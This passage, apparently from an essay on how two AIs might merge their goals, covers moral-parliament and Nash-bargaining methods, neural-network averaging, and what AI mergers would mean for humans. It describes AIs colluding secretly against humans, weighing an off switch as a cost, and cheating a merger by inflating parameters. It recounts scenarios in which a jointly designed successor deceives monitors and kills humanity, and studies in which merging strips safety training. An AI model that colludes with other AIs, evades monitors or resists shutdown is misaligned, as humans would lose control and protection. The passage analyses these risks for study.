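Philosophers call this fanaticism. The parliament resists it because the religion gets only one of the 100 delegates, however much value it places on a soul. That delegate could concede every other issue in return for a small donation to the mission, but has too little to offer to win the whole budget.

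This resistance may not be a virtue. Newberry and Ord cite a result by the philosopher Nick Beckstead that every approach to uncertainty is either reckless in this way, too timid about large gains, or intransitive. Their parliament can be intransitive, because majority votes can form cycles.

Newberry and Ord also argue that a parliament finds compromises that expected choiceworthiness misses, but this advantage is smaller than it looks. Suppose one option is worth 10 on the first theory and 1 on the second, another is worth 1 and 10, and a compromise is worth 5 on each. No weighted sum of these values ranks the compromise first, but delegates who maximize expected value wouldn't all accept it either. If the blocs are equal, for example, an even lottery between the first two options is worth 5.5 to each side. If the compromise were worth 7 on each theory, equal blocs would settle on it, but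 an equally weighted sum would also rank it first.

### Rescaling by variance

Expected choiceworthiness can also avoid fanaticism if the person rescales the theories before adding them up. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* recommends equalizing their variance, so that every theory has equal influence before credences are applied. She can do this by dividing each theory's values by their standard deviation. In the donor's case, this puts the two options 2 points apart on both theories. After weighting by credence, the charity wins by 1.98 to 0.02, no matter how much a soul is worth.

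The result depends on which options the variance covers. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) describes a person who is 60 percent sure that eating meat is fine and 40 percent sure that it is as bad as cannibalism. She only slightly prefers the taste of meat, so it seems right for her to avoid it. If the variance covers this choice alone, rescaling makes the gap between eating and avoiding meat the same size under both theories, and she eats meat because she gives the first theory more credence. If it covers many of her choices, the gap stays large under the second theory, because that theory ranks few other choices as equally serious. Avoiding meat can then have the higher rescaled sum.

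Including more options causes problems too, because hopeless options can affect the result. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine a grant-maker who receives four applications and is unsure whether all sentient animals matter or only humans.

| Application | Value if all sentient animals matter | Value if only humans matter |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
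| Eradicating a disease locally | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

If his credences are equal and he has only the first three applications, eradicating the disease wins under variance rescaling, with a total of 5.7 against 4.7 for the cash transfers. The rat experiment is a poor choice on both theories, but adding it makes the cash transfers win by 2.45 to 2.42. It raises the standard deviation in the first column from about 4 to 28, which shrinks the rescaled differences between the other applications on that theory. He can prevent this reversal by measuring the variance only over Pareto-optimal options.

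### Inventing a disagreement point

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt replace the parliament's unspecified negotiations with the Nash solution. They use credences as exponents, so the person maximizes

$$(V_1(x) - d_1)^{p_1}\,(V_2(x) - d_2)^{p_2}$$

where d₁ and d₂ are the values of disagreement. This formula needs no common scale, since multiplying all of one theory's values by a million doesn't change which option has the highest product. Nor does it matter whether she counts two identical versions of a theory as one theory or two, because their exponents add up. The joint-bargaining paradox, in which agents lose influence by fusing, therefore doesn't arise.

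The formula does need a disagreement point. A and B can estimate theirs from their chances in a war, but moral theories can't fight or walk out of the talks. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt accept that there may be no fact about what would happen if theories failed to agree, so they look for a disagreement point that makes the method give sensible answers. They consider three main candidates:

- each theory gets the worst value it assigns to any available option;
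- a lottery picks one theory to decide, with chances equal to the credences;
- the person does nothing, or does whatever is best for nonmoral reasons.

The choice of disagreement point matters a great deal. Suppose X and Y are the only two options, and the theory with 99 percent credence favors X while the theory with 1 percent favors Y. With the first disagreement point, the Nash solution is a lottery that gives Y a 1 percent chance. Now suppose disagreement means doing nothing. On the main theory, doing nothing is worse than Y by 100 times as much as Y is worse than X. On the other theory, it is exactly as bad as X. The Nash solution is then Y for certain, because the main theory's delegates have so much to lose from disagreement that they concede everything. Nash bargaining therefore isn't fully immune to fanaticism.

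Hopeless options can also affect the Nash solution. If the grant-maker uses the first disagreement point, adding the rat experiment moves the grant from the disease to the cash transfers, as before. Counting only Pareto-optimal options prevents this here too.

Some problems are easier to handle with theories than with agents. *Metanormative Methods*, a guide from the research organization Rethink Priorities, quotes the philosopher William MacAskill's point that a theory's ranking of the options can't be concealed. A person who misstated the ranking "would only be deceiving herself." The guide also asks whether theories should be able to extort one another and, if not, how a formal model could forbid it. For a single person, this is a question about how to design the model, but A and B can't rule out extortion by choosing a different model.

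Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise another objection that applies more to people than to AI agents. Someone torn between poverty and animal welfare may want to divide her donations, and the Nash solution can justify this even if each theory values every extra dollar as much as the last. But it equally supports giving the whole sum to one cause chosen by a weighted coin toss, which few such donors would find as attractive. Two AIs that care only about expected utility would have no reason to prefer the split.

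### Which decisions belong together

The Nash solution also depends on how the person groups her decisions. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die. She must also give a fixed budget either to local homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She gives equal credence to total utilitarianism and common-sense morality.

| Combination | Value on utilitarianism | Value on common-sense morality |
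|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny treats this as one decision with four options, the Nash solution is to let two die and reduce extinction risk, which is worth 9 on both theories. If she treats it as two decisions, there is nothing to trade within either one, and she tosses a fair coin for each. Each combination has a probability of one quarter, and the expected value is 0 on both theories.

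A weighted sum with fixed scales recommends the good combination whether Jenny groups the decisions or takes them separately. Kaczmarek and colleagues note that rescaling the theories can make the sum's recommendation depend on the grouping too. For example, if Jenny rescales separately for each decision, both decisions end in a tie.

She could avoid the problem by making one plan for her whole life, but nobody could work out such a plan. Far-reaching bargains can also have odd results. One puzzle discussed online arises whenever theories can trade influence. Suppose a person finds egoism and total utilitarianism equally plausible, and doesn't know whether the universe can support few lives or an enormous number. The utilitarian delegates have far more at stake if the number is enormous, so they trade their influence in a small universe for more influence in a vast one. If she then learns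 that the universe is small, she has to live selfishly, even though she still finds utilitarianism as plausible as egoism.

She is in the same position as Bob after his bet on the cake, except that nobody can hold her to the deal. But if she ignores it, the delegates had no reason to make it.

In the 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of expected choiceworthiness, mainly because of the grouping problem and the coin toss. The published version, which Kaczmarek and colleagues quote, concludes only that bargaining is neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

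### A market instead of a parliament

Kaczmarek and colleagues revive the bargaining approach with a different, market-inspired disagreement point. Each theory's representative owns a share of the person's resources equal to the person's credence in that theory, and spends it as the theory recommends unless a deal is better for everyone involved.

Suppose a donor has 60 percent credence in a theory on which a dollar for deworming children does five times as much good as a dollar for soup kitchens, and 40 percent credence in a theory that reverses the ratio. On a common scale, expected choiceworthiness is 3.4 per dollar for deworming and 2.6 for soup kitchens, so she gives all her money to deworming. Under the market model, the representatives of the two theories have nothing to trade, so she splits her money 60 to 40.

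A deal is possible if the theories work against each other. In another example, a donor is torn equally between a theory that favors more births and one that favors fewer. If half her money goes to fertility treatment and half to contraception, the effects cancel out and both theories value the result at 0. Both value spending everything on malaria nets at 3, so their representatives agree to that. Without a deal, each side would use its resources to undo what the other achieves, as in a war.

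Some choices can't be split. For these, each representative gets a lottery ticket with a chance of deciding equal to the credence in its theory. The example is a flooded mine with ten giraffes in one shaft and 20 canaries in the other. Blocking one shaft saves all the animals in it and drowns the rest, while blocking neither saves six giraffes and 12 canaries. On one theory all these animals count equally, and on the other a canary counts a quarter as much as a giraffe. With equal credences, the lottery is worth 15 on the first theory and 7.5 on the second. Blocking neither shaft is worth 18 and 9, so both representatives accept it. (The paper's table lists 16 and 8, a slip that doesn't affect the result.)

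If no such deal exists, the lottery can lead to unsettling choices. Someone with 10 percent credence in a theory under which they should push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two others would have a 10 percent chance of pushing him. One of the three authors finds this plausible, and another finds it "wildly unattractive." Their alternative is to take whichever action has the highest chance in the lottery, which here means not pushing him.

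Kaczmarek and colleagues propose to answer the grouping problem by treating a person's options as the plans she can decide on at that moment. Jenny can easily decide on both matters at once, so she should choose the good combination. This handles the example well, but it makes the right action depend on how far ahead someone can plan. Two people with the same credences, facing the same choices, could get different advice because one has a better memory.

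### Rethink Priorities' parliament tool

Rethink Priorities has built an online tool for comparing these methods. Users fill a parliament with delegates for worldviews that differ on whose welfare matters, how much future people count and how much risk is acceptable. The parliament then divides a budget among charitable projects chosen from a list of 19 hypothetical ones.

In one test, the researchers modeled a parliament on a 2019 survey of effective altruists, members of a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. About two thirds of the delegates were utilitarians of various kinds. The test compared nine projects in global health, animal welfare and the prevention of global catastrophes.

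| Method | How it spends the budget |
|---|---|
| Follow the most probable worldview | Mostly on preventing global catastrophes |
| Maximize expected choiceworthiness | On shrimp welfare and AI risk |
| Ranked-choice voting | All on shrimp welfare |
| Approval voting | On a broad mix, with little for standard global health projects |
| Market shares or Nash bargaining | On the widest mix of all |

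The last two methods behave almost identically because the representatives rarely find a deal. Rethink Priorities explains that two worldviews usually compromise on a project only if each rates it at least half as highly as its own favorite. The guide suggests that bets might be more common in true bargaining. For example, a worldview focused on the long-term future could take more money now and give some back if AI advances slowly.

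The tool also shows a limit to the Nash solution's resistance to high stakes. When the researchers increased the assumed scale of one project against existential threats tenfold, both expected choiceworthiness and Nash bargaining began to favor it, while approval voting did not. Multiplying all of a theory's values by the same number does not change the Nash solution, but here only one project became more valuable, which changed how worldviews ranked it against the others.

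These results illustrate the methods but are weak evidence about what to fund, because the projects are invented and the researchers chose default scales that gave intuitive rankings. Later versions deal with more specific decisions. *Customizable Moral Parliament tools for better decision-making* describes parliaments for comparing global health charities and for prioritizing among farmed chickens, fish, shrimp and insects. Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues apply the tool to allocating healthcare.

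## Averaging neural networks as a practical counterpart

A moral parliament works with values already written down as numbers. Developers can also combine neural networks without writing down their values, by averaging the networks' parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. If two networks have the same structure, each parameter of one has a counterpart in the other, and averaging every pair gives a new network without further training. Public model collections host tens of thousands of models merged by this kind of arithmetic, according to *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026). Machine learning researchers usually call parameters "weights," but these parameters are unrelated to the weights in a successor's sum.

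### Averaging models and averaging rewards

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, describe the version closest to a merger of goals. It relies on rewards, which are scores that training pushes a model to increase, for example a score for how harmless its answers are. The developer takes one pretrained model, trains a separate copy on each reward, and then averages the copies:

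$$\theta = \lambda_1\theta_1 + \lambda_2\theta_2$$

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters of the two copies, and the coefficients λ₁ and λ₂ add up to 1. The developer can vary the coefficients to get a range of compromises from only two training runs.

The alternative is to train a single model on the weighted reward λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂. This is much closer to Harsanyi's sum because training then optimizes the combined goal directly. Averaging parameters instead picks a point between the models that do best on each goal separately, and that point may not be the best compromise.

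Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, illustrate the difference with a toy model that has only two parameters, x and y. Its rewards are

$$R_1 = -(x-1)^2 - (y-1)^2, \qquad R_2 = -(x-3)^2 - 4(y+1)^2$$

R₁ is highest at (1, 1) and R₂ at (3, −1), and each is 0 at its highest point. The table compares several ways to combine them.

| Method | Parameters | R₁ | R₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss between the two trained models | (1, 1) or (3, −1) | −4 | −10 |
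| Equal average of the two models | (2, 0) | −2 | −5 |
| One model trained on 0.5R₁ + 0.5R₂ | (2, −0.6) | −3.56 | −1.64 |
| One model trained on 0.7R₁ + 0.3R₂ | (1.6, −0.26) | −1.96 | −4.13 |

The average beats the coin toss on both rewards, but it isn't Pareto-optimal, because the model in the last row beats it on both. R₂ depends on y four times as strongly as R₁ does. Training on a weighted reward accounts for this difference, but averaging the finished models doesn't.

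For the same reason, averaging largely avoids the problem of choosing a common scale. If R₂ were ten times as large, its best model would still be at (3, −1) and the average at (2, 0), but a model trained on the equally weighted rewards would move to about (2.8, −0.95). In practice the scale still has some effect, because developers usually penalize a language model for moving away from its starting point during this kind of training, and a larger reward outweighs more of the penalty.

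### Why averaging works at all

Averaging two good networks can easily produce a useless one. For example, a network can compute the absolute value of a number with two hidden units. One unit multiplies the input by 1 and the other by −1, each replaces a negative result with 0, and the network adds the two results. Swapping the units doesn't change the output, so a second network with the multipliers −1 and 1 computes the same function. In the average of the two networks, both multipliers are 0, so the output is 0 for every input.

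Large networks have many such interchangeable units, and separate training runs can arrange them differently. Averaging works if the networks have linear mode connectivity. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) defines this as error rising practically not at all along the straight line between two networks' parameters.

Networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model usually have no barrier between them, meaning that performance doesn't drop sharply along the straight line between their parameters. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) found no barrier between image classifiers fine-tuned from one pretrained model, but clear barriers between classifiers trained from scratch, even when both runs started from the same random parameters. The fine-tuned models' parameters also stayed much closer together. On clip-art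 images, the distance between two fine-tuned models was 178, compared with 822 for two trained from scratch.

Two AIs from different developers would probably lack this common origin. Researchers can sometimes compensate by rearranging one network before averaging. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) reordered the hidden units of separately trained image classifiers and completely removed the barrier between them, though they also give a counterexample where a barrier remains.

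Language models are harder to average because their internal representations can differ by rotations and changes of scale as well as by the order of units. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, measured the barrier as the highest loss on the line between two models, minus the average loss of the two models. For two language models with a billion parameters each, the barrier was 4.60. After similar parts of the networks were matched up, it was 4.75. They then adjusted both models in ways that don't affect what either computes, choosing adjustments that would make the mixtures between them predict text well. This lowered the barrier to 0.23. Their method did considerably worse on another model family with 7 billion parameters.

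This is impressive progress, but it isn't yet much use to rivals. The method only works on models with compatible designs and vocabularies, and Li and Shen expect difficulties with models that have learned substantially different objectives. A low barrier also shows only that the mixture still predicts text well, which it could do even if it had lost the goals of both originals.

### Three kinds of soup

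The earliest of the main results came from averaging models that shared a goal. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, fine-tuned an image model 72 times to classify the same photographs, with different training settings each time. The best single model was right 80.38 percent of the time, and the average of all 72 was right 79.97 percent. A "greedy soup", which starts with the best model and tries adding the others one by one, keeping each only if accuracy on held-out photographs doesn't fall, reached 81.03 percent. With a much larger model, a greedy soup reached 90.94 percent, a record at the time, compared with 90.78 percent for the best single model.

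In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues combined models with different skills using task vectors, each of which is a fine-tuned model's parameters minus those of the pretrained model. Adding the task vectors for two image classification tasks to the pretrained model gave one model that kept, on average, 98.9 percent of the specialized models' accuracy. With all eight tasks, the best result was 91.2 percent. The vectors for different tasks were nearly perpendicular, which may explain why they interfered so little. Conflicting goals may interfere more, since A's training could increase the same parameters that B's training decreases.

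Developers can also subtract task vectors. Ilharco and colleagues trained a copy of GPT-2 to write toxic comments and subtracted the resulting vector from the original model. The share of toxic output fell from 4.8 to 0.8 percent, and the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. In a merger, subtraction would correspond to a negative weight, which A and B would both rule out, but a developer who merges models is free to use one.

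Rame and colleagues applied averaging to preferences instead of skills. In one experiment, a language model with 7 billion parameters summarized news articles, with one reward for completeness and another for factual accuracy. They compared averaging with training a series of models on different weightings of the rewards. For each method, they measured the area between its best trade-offs and an ideal point, so a smaller area is better. On news articles, averaging scored 0.367 and the weighted rewards 0.340. On Reddit posts, averaging was slightly ahead, at 1.176 against 1.186. Averaging therefore came close to the other method while needing only two training runs instead of one for each weighting. In other experiments, averaging did better at generating images and slightly worse at teaching a simulated humanoid to walk.

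These results depend on a condition that has a simple interpretation as a bargain:

$$R_k(\lambda_1\theta_1 + \lambda_2\theta_2) \;\ge\; \lambda_1 R_k(\theta_1) + \lambda_2 R_k(\theta_2)$$

for each reward R_k. The right-hand side is the expected reward from a lottery that keeps the first model with probability λ₁ and the second with probability λ₂. If the condition holds, both parties like the averaged model at least as well as drawing lots over which AI to delete. Rame and colleagues found that it held in their experiments, but they call it a working hypothesis and prove it, approximately, only for a simplified case.

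### Newer methods for several preferences

If a user wants helpfulness to count for 70 percent and harmlessness for 30 percent, the natural choice is to average the two models in those proportions. Rame and colleagues found this close to optimal for image captions, but Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026) report in *Evolutionary Soups* that it loses up to 24.7 percent of the attainable utility on a summarization task. One reason is that the best mixture depends on the request. A model may need more of the harmlessness training for a dangerous request than for a recipe, even if the user's preferences are the same.

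Kong and colleagues therefore use a small additional network that chooses a new mixture for each input and each layer. On all three tasks, this method achieved the highest weighted reward of the adjustable methods they compared. On the assistant task, which combines harmlessness, helpfulness and humor, training a separate model for each set of preferences still worked better. Kong and colleagues attribute this gap to the limited range of behavior that a mixture of already trained models can reach.

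Xie and colleagues instead train each copy on a blend of all the rewards, with one reward dominant. In the toy example, averaging a model trained on 0.6R₁ + 0.4R₂ with one trained on 0.4R₁ + 0.6R₂ gives (2, −0.58), almost exactly the best point for equal weights. The improvement comes from making the models more alike before averaging them. *VC-Soup* (2026) likewise warns that merging models trained on inconsistent values weakens the merged model's alignment with those values.

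Averaging has also lost much of its advantage in compute. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, train one model to follow weights stated in its prompt, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." They train it on the reward with those weights and shift training toward the weights on which it currently performs worst. The table shows their results for harmlessness and helpfulness on a set of questions that includes many dangerous requests. Coverage measures how much of the range of possible outcomes a method's trade-offs cover, and higher is better in the last two columns.

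| Method | Training time (GPU hours) | Coverage | Weighted reward for the worst-served preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 18.5 | 8.79 | 0.29 |
| Bone Soups | at least 18.8 | 9.48 | 0.41 |
| One model with weights in the prompt | 9.0 | 10.59 | 0.76 |

Training a separate model for each of eleven sets of weights took 102 GPU hours. The comparison is slightly unfair to Bone Soups because Lee and colleagues left out its final tuning step, which in the released code uses data that overlap with the training set. On summarization, Bone Soups was about level in coverage and did better on the preference it served worst. All these tests used a language model from 2023, so the margins could differ for current systems. Still, the method that optimizes the weighted sum directly did best where the two goals really conflicted.

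### What merging does to safety training

Safety training, like any other training, changes a model's parameters, so averaging can dilute its effects. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) mixed each of two instruction-trained models with its own pretrained version. As the pretrained share grew, the mixtures' safety scores on a test of toxic language fell to roughly the level of the pretrained models. Their scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed, so the mixtures had become less restrained without becoming more knowledgeable.

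Merging in a specialist model can have a similar effect. *When Skills Meet Safety* cites a 2024 study by Hammoud and colleagues, which found that an aligned model becomes less safe if developers naively merge it with models trained for particular skills. Later studies found that the rate of harmful responses can rise sharply in the worst cases.

But merging doesn't always weaken safety. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) merged all ten pairs of five specialized models, each derived from an aligned model. The merged models gave almost no harmful answers when nobody was trying to trick them. The most likely explanation for the different results is that averaging preserves safety training if all the models being merged have it, but loses some if one doesn't.

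Even this rule has exceptions. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) shows that models which each refuse harmful requests can merge into one that complies, and that someone can prepare a model to cause this. B could therefore examine A's model thoroughly, find nothing wrong, and still end up with a dangerous successor, so A and B would have to test the merged model itself.

Developers have several ways to limit the damage. SafeMERGE merges only selected layers to preserve safety training. Developers can also subtract a task vector for the unwanted behavior, as Ilharco and colleagues did with toxic comments. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that strong corrections of this kind often make a model less fluent and less capable, while cautious ones may leave the problem in place. It adds that the same arithmetic can also be used to remove safety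 training.

Merging can also dilute misalignment. Models trained on a narrow kind of bad behavior sometimes misbehave in unrelated situations too, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (2026) compares how well the trained behavior and these side effects survive merging. Methods designed to reduce interference between models weakened both the most, and the side effects somewhat more than the trained behavior. A developer might welcome this as a partial cure, but in a merger between agents it would mean that a party's broader goals could fade from the successor faster than the specific behavior the parties had tested.

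### Testing whether goals have merged

High rewards don't show that a merged model has combined the preferences of its originals. A more direct test would use the method of Mazeika and colleagues, who fit a utility function to a language model's choices between pairs of outcomes. A researcher could put the same questions to two models and to their average, which would give the utility functions U₁, U₂ and U_m. If averaging merges goals in Harsanyi's sense, there should be positive weights and a constant c for which

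$$U_m = w_1 U_1 + w_2 U_2 + c$$

holds for all the outcomes, apart from noise. The weights need not equal the coefficients λ₁ and λ₂, but if no positive weights fit, the average has some other goal.

The researcher could also look for cycles in the models' preferences. If the two originals had few cycles and the averaged model had many, averaging would have damaged their preferences instead of combining them. Another check is whether the averaged model prefers an option whenever both originals do. To match Harsanyi's conditions, this check should include gambles as well as sure outcomes.

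The test is only as good as the utility functions it relies on. Mazeika and colleagues ask whether language models have values or merely parrot opinions, and they take the fact that larger models choose more coherently as evidence of values. Coherence seems too weak to settle the question, because a model that imitated one consistent writer would also choose consistently. It would be more convincing if the fitted utilities predicted what a model does when working on a task whose outcome it can affect.

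### Could A and B build their successor this way?

If A and B descended from the same pretrained model, averaging their parameters would be an attractive way to build their successor. Neither would have to extract its goals from its network or state them. Either could also easily check the construction by recomputing the average and comparing it with the successor's parameters. But each would have to show the other all its parameters before the deal was complete, and these could reveal its plans and weaknesses to an enemy.

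They could also cheat by exaggerating. Let θ₀ be the parameters of their common ancestor, and let τ_A and τ_B be the changes that training made to produce A and B. If A secretly doubles its change before submitting its parameters, the equal average becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_0 + 2\tau_A) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_0 + \tau_B) = \theta_0 + \tau_A + \tfrac{1}{2}\tau_B$$

A's training now counts twice as much as B's. They could agree to rescale both changes to the same length, but that would be a convention, like rescaling utilities to the range from 0 to 1. Rescaling would favor an AI that needed only a small change to acquire its goals.

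A and B would still have to bargain over the coefficients, and each would reject any mixture that seemed worse than war. In the soup experiments, the researchers choose the coefficients themselves or match them to a user's preferences, and a greedy soup leaves out any model that doesn't help. These experiments have no disagreement point, because the models can't refuse to take part and the developer still has the originals if the mixture turns out badly.

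To make that comparison, they would have to predict what the mixture would do. With a weighted sum of utilities, A can at least work out which outcomes the successor will aim for. A can't work this out from knowing that its parameters have a coefficient of 0.5. In the toy example, that coefficient produces a model that would not be the best choice under any pair of utility weights. Averages take so little work to produce that A and B could build many and test each one before handing over any resources. But the models would have no power during the tests, and a model's behavior could change once it controlled everything A and B own.

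## What mergers between AIs would mean for humans

So far, A and B have divided 100 units as if nobody else had a claim to them. If they are the most powerful AIs on Earth, those units include the land, energy and materials that humans live on. Pareto-optimality and the bargaining solutions depend only on the utilities of the parties to a deal, so a merger that is excellent for A and B can be disastrous for everyone else.

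### Why a peaceful deal might exclude humans

A war between A and B would endanger humans too, so humans would benefit from a merger that prevents it. But A and B need consent only from those who could hurt them or withhold something they want. If humans can do neither, A and B can split all 100 units, including any that humans now use. The merger also ends a rivalry that might have helped humans, because A and B each had a reason to seek human allies while they were enemies. The successor would not have to compete with a rival for human support.

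Hanson hopes that humans could live safely under the law AIs use among themselves. In the 2019 discussion of Dai's claim that AIs will coordinate easily, one commenter replied by comparing humans to the peoples whom European powers colonized. Those powers fought each other constantly, yet they divided up much of Africa, Asia and the Americas more or less peacefully. The commenter imagines a Native American who expects to benefit from whatever laws keep the peace among Europeans, and is disastrously wrong. The commenter expects AIs to find a way to exclude humans from their deals, even if the AIs' owners told them to compete.

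The colonial analogy holds in that a treaty mainly protects those who can enforce it. It fits the starting conditions less well, because European states never answered to the people they colonized, whereas developers train AIs and, at first, control the machines they run on. Another participant doubted that AIs will coordinate easily, since a program that can copy itself anywhere is hard to punish for breaking an agreement.

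### An off switch makes an AI harder to merge with

One way to keep humans in control is to build AIs that let humans shut them down or change how they work. Dai argues that an AI with this safeguard could not merge with one that lacks it. Suppose humans can shut down B but not A. If the successor has an off switch, humans can stop the machine that now holds all of A's resources, and if it has none, B has given up the safeguard. The same problem arises if both AIs have off switches but different people control them. AIs without the safeguard could merge freely and gain from it, so developers who install it would be at a competitive disadvantage.

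An off switch probably doesn't make such a merger impossible, because A can treat shutdown as a risk like any other. If a shutdown would leave A with nothing, and A thinks it will happen with probability q, then a merger that gives A 58 units is worth 58(1 − q) to it. War is worth 48, so A prefers the merger if q is below about 17 percent. But q will be highest if A wants things that humans would object to, which is when humans most need the switch.

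A and B could sign a contract instead, which would let humans keep their switch on B. So the penalty Dai describes is no larger than the advantage of merging over a contract. In the purple paperclip example, that advantage was 5 of every 100 units a year, not counting the one-time work of building the successor. It would be much larger for two AIs that couldn't enforce a contract.

### What a small weight buys

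A and B might give human interests a weight of only 1 percent in the successor's sum. Even if total resources are very large, this may not leave humans with much, because a 1 percent weight does not guarantee them 1 percent of the resources. The table shows how many of the 100 units humans get if the remaining weight goes to one other utility function of the same form.

| Utility of x units | Human weight 1% | Human weight 10% | Human weight 25% | Weight that secures at least 1 unit |
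|---|---|---|---|---|
| log x | 1 | 10 | 25 | 1% |
| √x | 0.01 | 1.2 | 10 | 9% |
| x | 0 | 0 | 0 | over 50% |

Humans can do better than the last two rows suggest if they want little. Suppose both utilities run from 0 to 1. The other party's utility rises evenly over all 100 units, while human utility rises evenly over the first s units and then stays flat. With a human weight of 1 percent, each of the first s units given to humans adds 0.01/s to the weighted sum, while a unit given to the other party adds 0.0099. Humans therefore get the 1 unit they need if that satisfies them completely, but they get none if they need 2.

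If 100 units represent all the space that AIs could ever reach, 1 unit is vastly more than the solar system. But it would be reckless to rely on the successor satisfying humans just because doing so takes few resources. A guaranteed minimum is safer than a weight in the merged utility function, because a promise of 1 unit guarantees the same amount whatever shape the utility functions have.

### An ally at the table, or a shared machine

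Humans might not have to negotiate for themselves. If B shares human values, the 42 units it gets from A in effect go to humans. This could work even if B is weak, since with linear utilities and a 5 percent chance of winning a war, B would still get 14 units under the Nash solution.

This works less well if B is only partly aligned. Suppose B's utility is 0.9 times the square root of the units spent on its own goals plus 0.1 times the square root of the units spent on humans. A successor that inherits this function gives humans only 1.2 percent of whatever B's side receives, or about half a unit out of 42.

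Critch and Russell hoped instead that humans would merge their claims on a single machine. *Servant of Many Masters* describes two nations, allies or adversaries, that must decide whether to share a very powerful AI system. If they can't agree on what it should do, each may build its own, and the resulting race leaves both with less time to make their systems safe. Critch says his main reason for writing the paper was to prevent such races. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* adds that asking whose values a shared system ought to serve is pointless unless sharing is attractive enough for the system to exist.

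In this kind of merger, human utilities go into the sum from the start. The merger still protects only those who take part, so a third country could end up like the colonized peoples. It also requires someone to know how to align a powerful AI with even one party's goals, a problem that Critch's paper assumes is solved.

### Two scenarios from the same team

AI 2027, a scenario from April 2025, has an ending in which a merger leads to human extinction. An American company and a Chinese company each build a superintelligence with goals its developers didn't intend. The two AIs secretly agree to support each other against humans, while each urges its own government to build up weapons. They then propose a way out of the arms race in which both countries would replace their AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which supposedly wants America, China and everyone else to flourish.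 International monitors watch the United States install it.

Consensus-1 actually serves a compromise between the two AIs' goals. The monitors could check which program the chips were running but not what its goals were. Consensus-1 behaves well while robots fill the world with factories, then in mid-2030 it kills humanity with biological weapons and drones. Afterward, creatures bred to resemble humans sit in offices and approve of everything they see, because this satisfies some of the drives Consensus-1 inherited. In this scenario, a small weight on something close to human approval doesn't help humans.

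The second scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), ends better because one of its three leading AIs, Elara-3, really is aligned with its American developers. The other two, Agent-4 and Deep-2, control weapons in many countries but put their chance of taking over the world at only 10 percent. They offer to leave Earth alone if Elara-3 agrees to divide the rest of the universe. Deep-2 gets 50 percent of space, Agent-4 gets 25 percent, and Elara-3 manages the last 25 percent for the United States and its allies.

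The three AIs build an enforcer, also called Consensus-1, that holds them to the deal. Publicly, its job is to enforce an arms control treaty. It has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and the new chips it needs take nearly a year to make. Until those chips are ready, governments shut down about 90 percent of the computing power used for AI.

The two misaligned AIs together get 75 of the 100 units, more than the Nash solution would give them if utilities were linear. If they would win a war with probability 0.1, Elara-3 would win otherwise, and war would destroy D units, that solution gives the two of them 10 + 0.4D units. This is 18 units if war destroys 20, and only 50 if it destroys everything. In the scenario, they get more because Elara-3 dislikes risk and can't bear the deaths a war would cause, and its opponents know this. The human values that make an AI a good ally also make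 it easy to threaten.

The enforcer divides resources rather than blending values, so Elara-3's quarter doesn't depend on what the other two want. If 50, 25 and 25 were instead the weights in a successor's summed utility function, the human side would still get 25 units with logarithmic utilities, but only about 17 with square-root utilities. With linear utilities, Deep-2 would get everything.

Neither scenario is evidence that events would go this way. The second scenario's author finds it about as plausible that the deal collapses and a world war follows, and chose the version in which the deal holds largely because it was easier to model. Even in that version, many of the people who agreed to the deal are betrayed. The leaders of China and other authoritarian states sign the treaty without knowing about the division of space, and later lose power to a world government led by the United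 States.

### Can humans rely on being needed?

Without an ally, humans might still do well if AIs need their labor and institutions. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, tests this hope with a bargaining model. Humans get a share x of all resources and the AI gets the rest. The human payoff is

$$u_H(x) = 1 - e^{-sx}$$

where s is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans had everything and s was 1, so their payoff was about 0.63. If AI raises s to 10, a tenth of the resources makes them as well off as before.

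The AI's payoff is

$$(1-\alpha)\,G(x) + \alpha\,u_H(x)$$

where G is what it produces for its own goal. This is a successor's weighted sum again, with α as the weight on humans. The AI's output is proportional to its capability κ and to the resources it keeps. If humans get less than they need to keep working, its output falls to a fraction θ of what it would otherwise be, so θ = 1 means that the AI no longer needs them.

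If the AI gives humans no weight, it compensates them only for what they add. Both sides can then do better together than apart only if 1 − θ, the share of the AI's output that depends on humans, exceeds the share humans need, whether to keep working or to match their old standard of living. If humans need a tenth, for example, more than a tenth of the AI's output must depend on them. The AI's capability doesn't affect this condition, because a more capable AI gains more from cooperating but also produces more alone.

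Once the AI is fully independent, humans' one other source of leverage is the damage they could do if bargaining failed. In the example, they would need to be able to destroy more than a tenth of what the AI could produce. Mohseni expects this to become harder as AI output grows.

After that, humans depend on the AI's concern for them. For an independent AI, Mohseni proves that α must be at least

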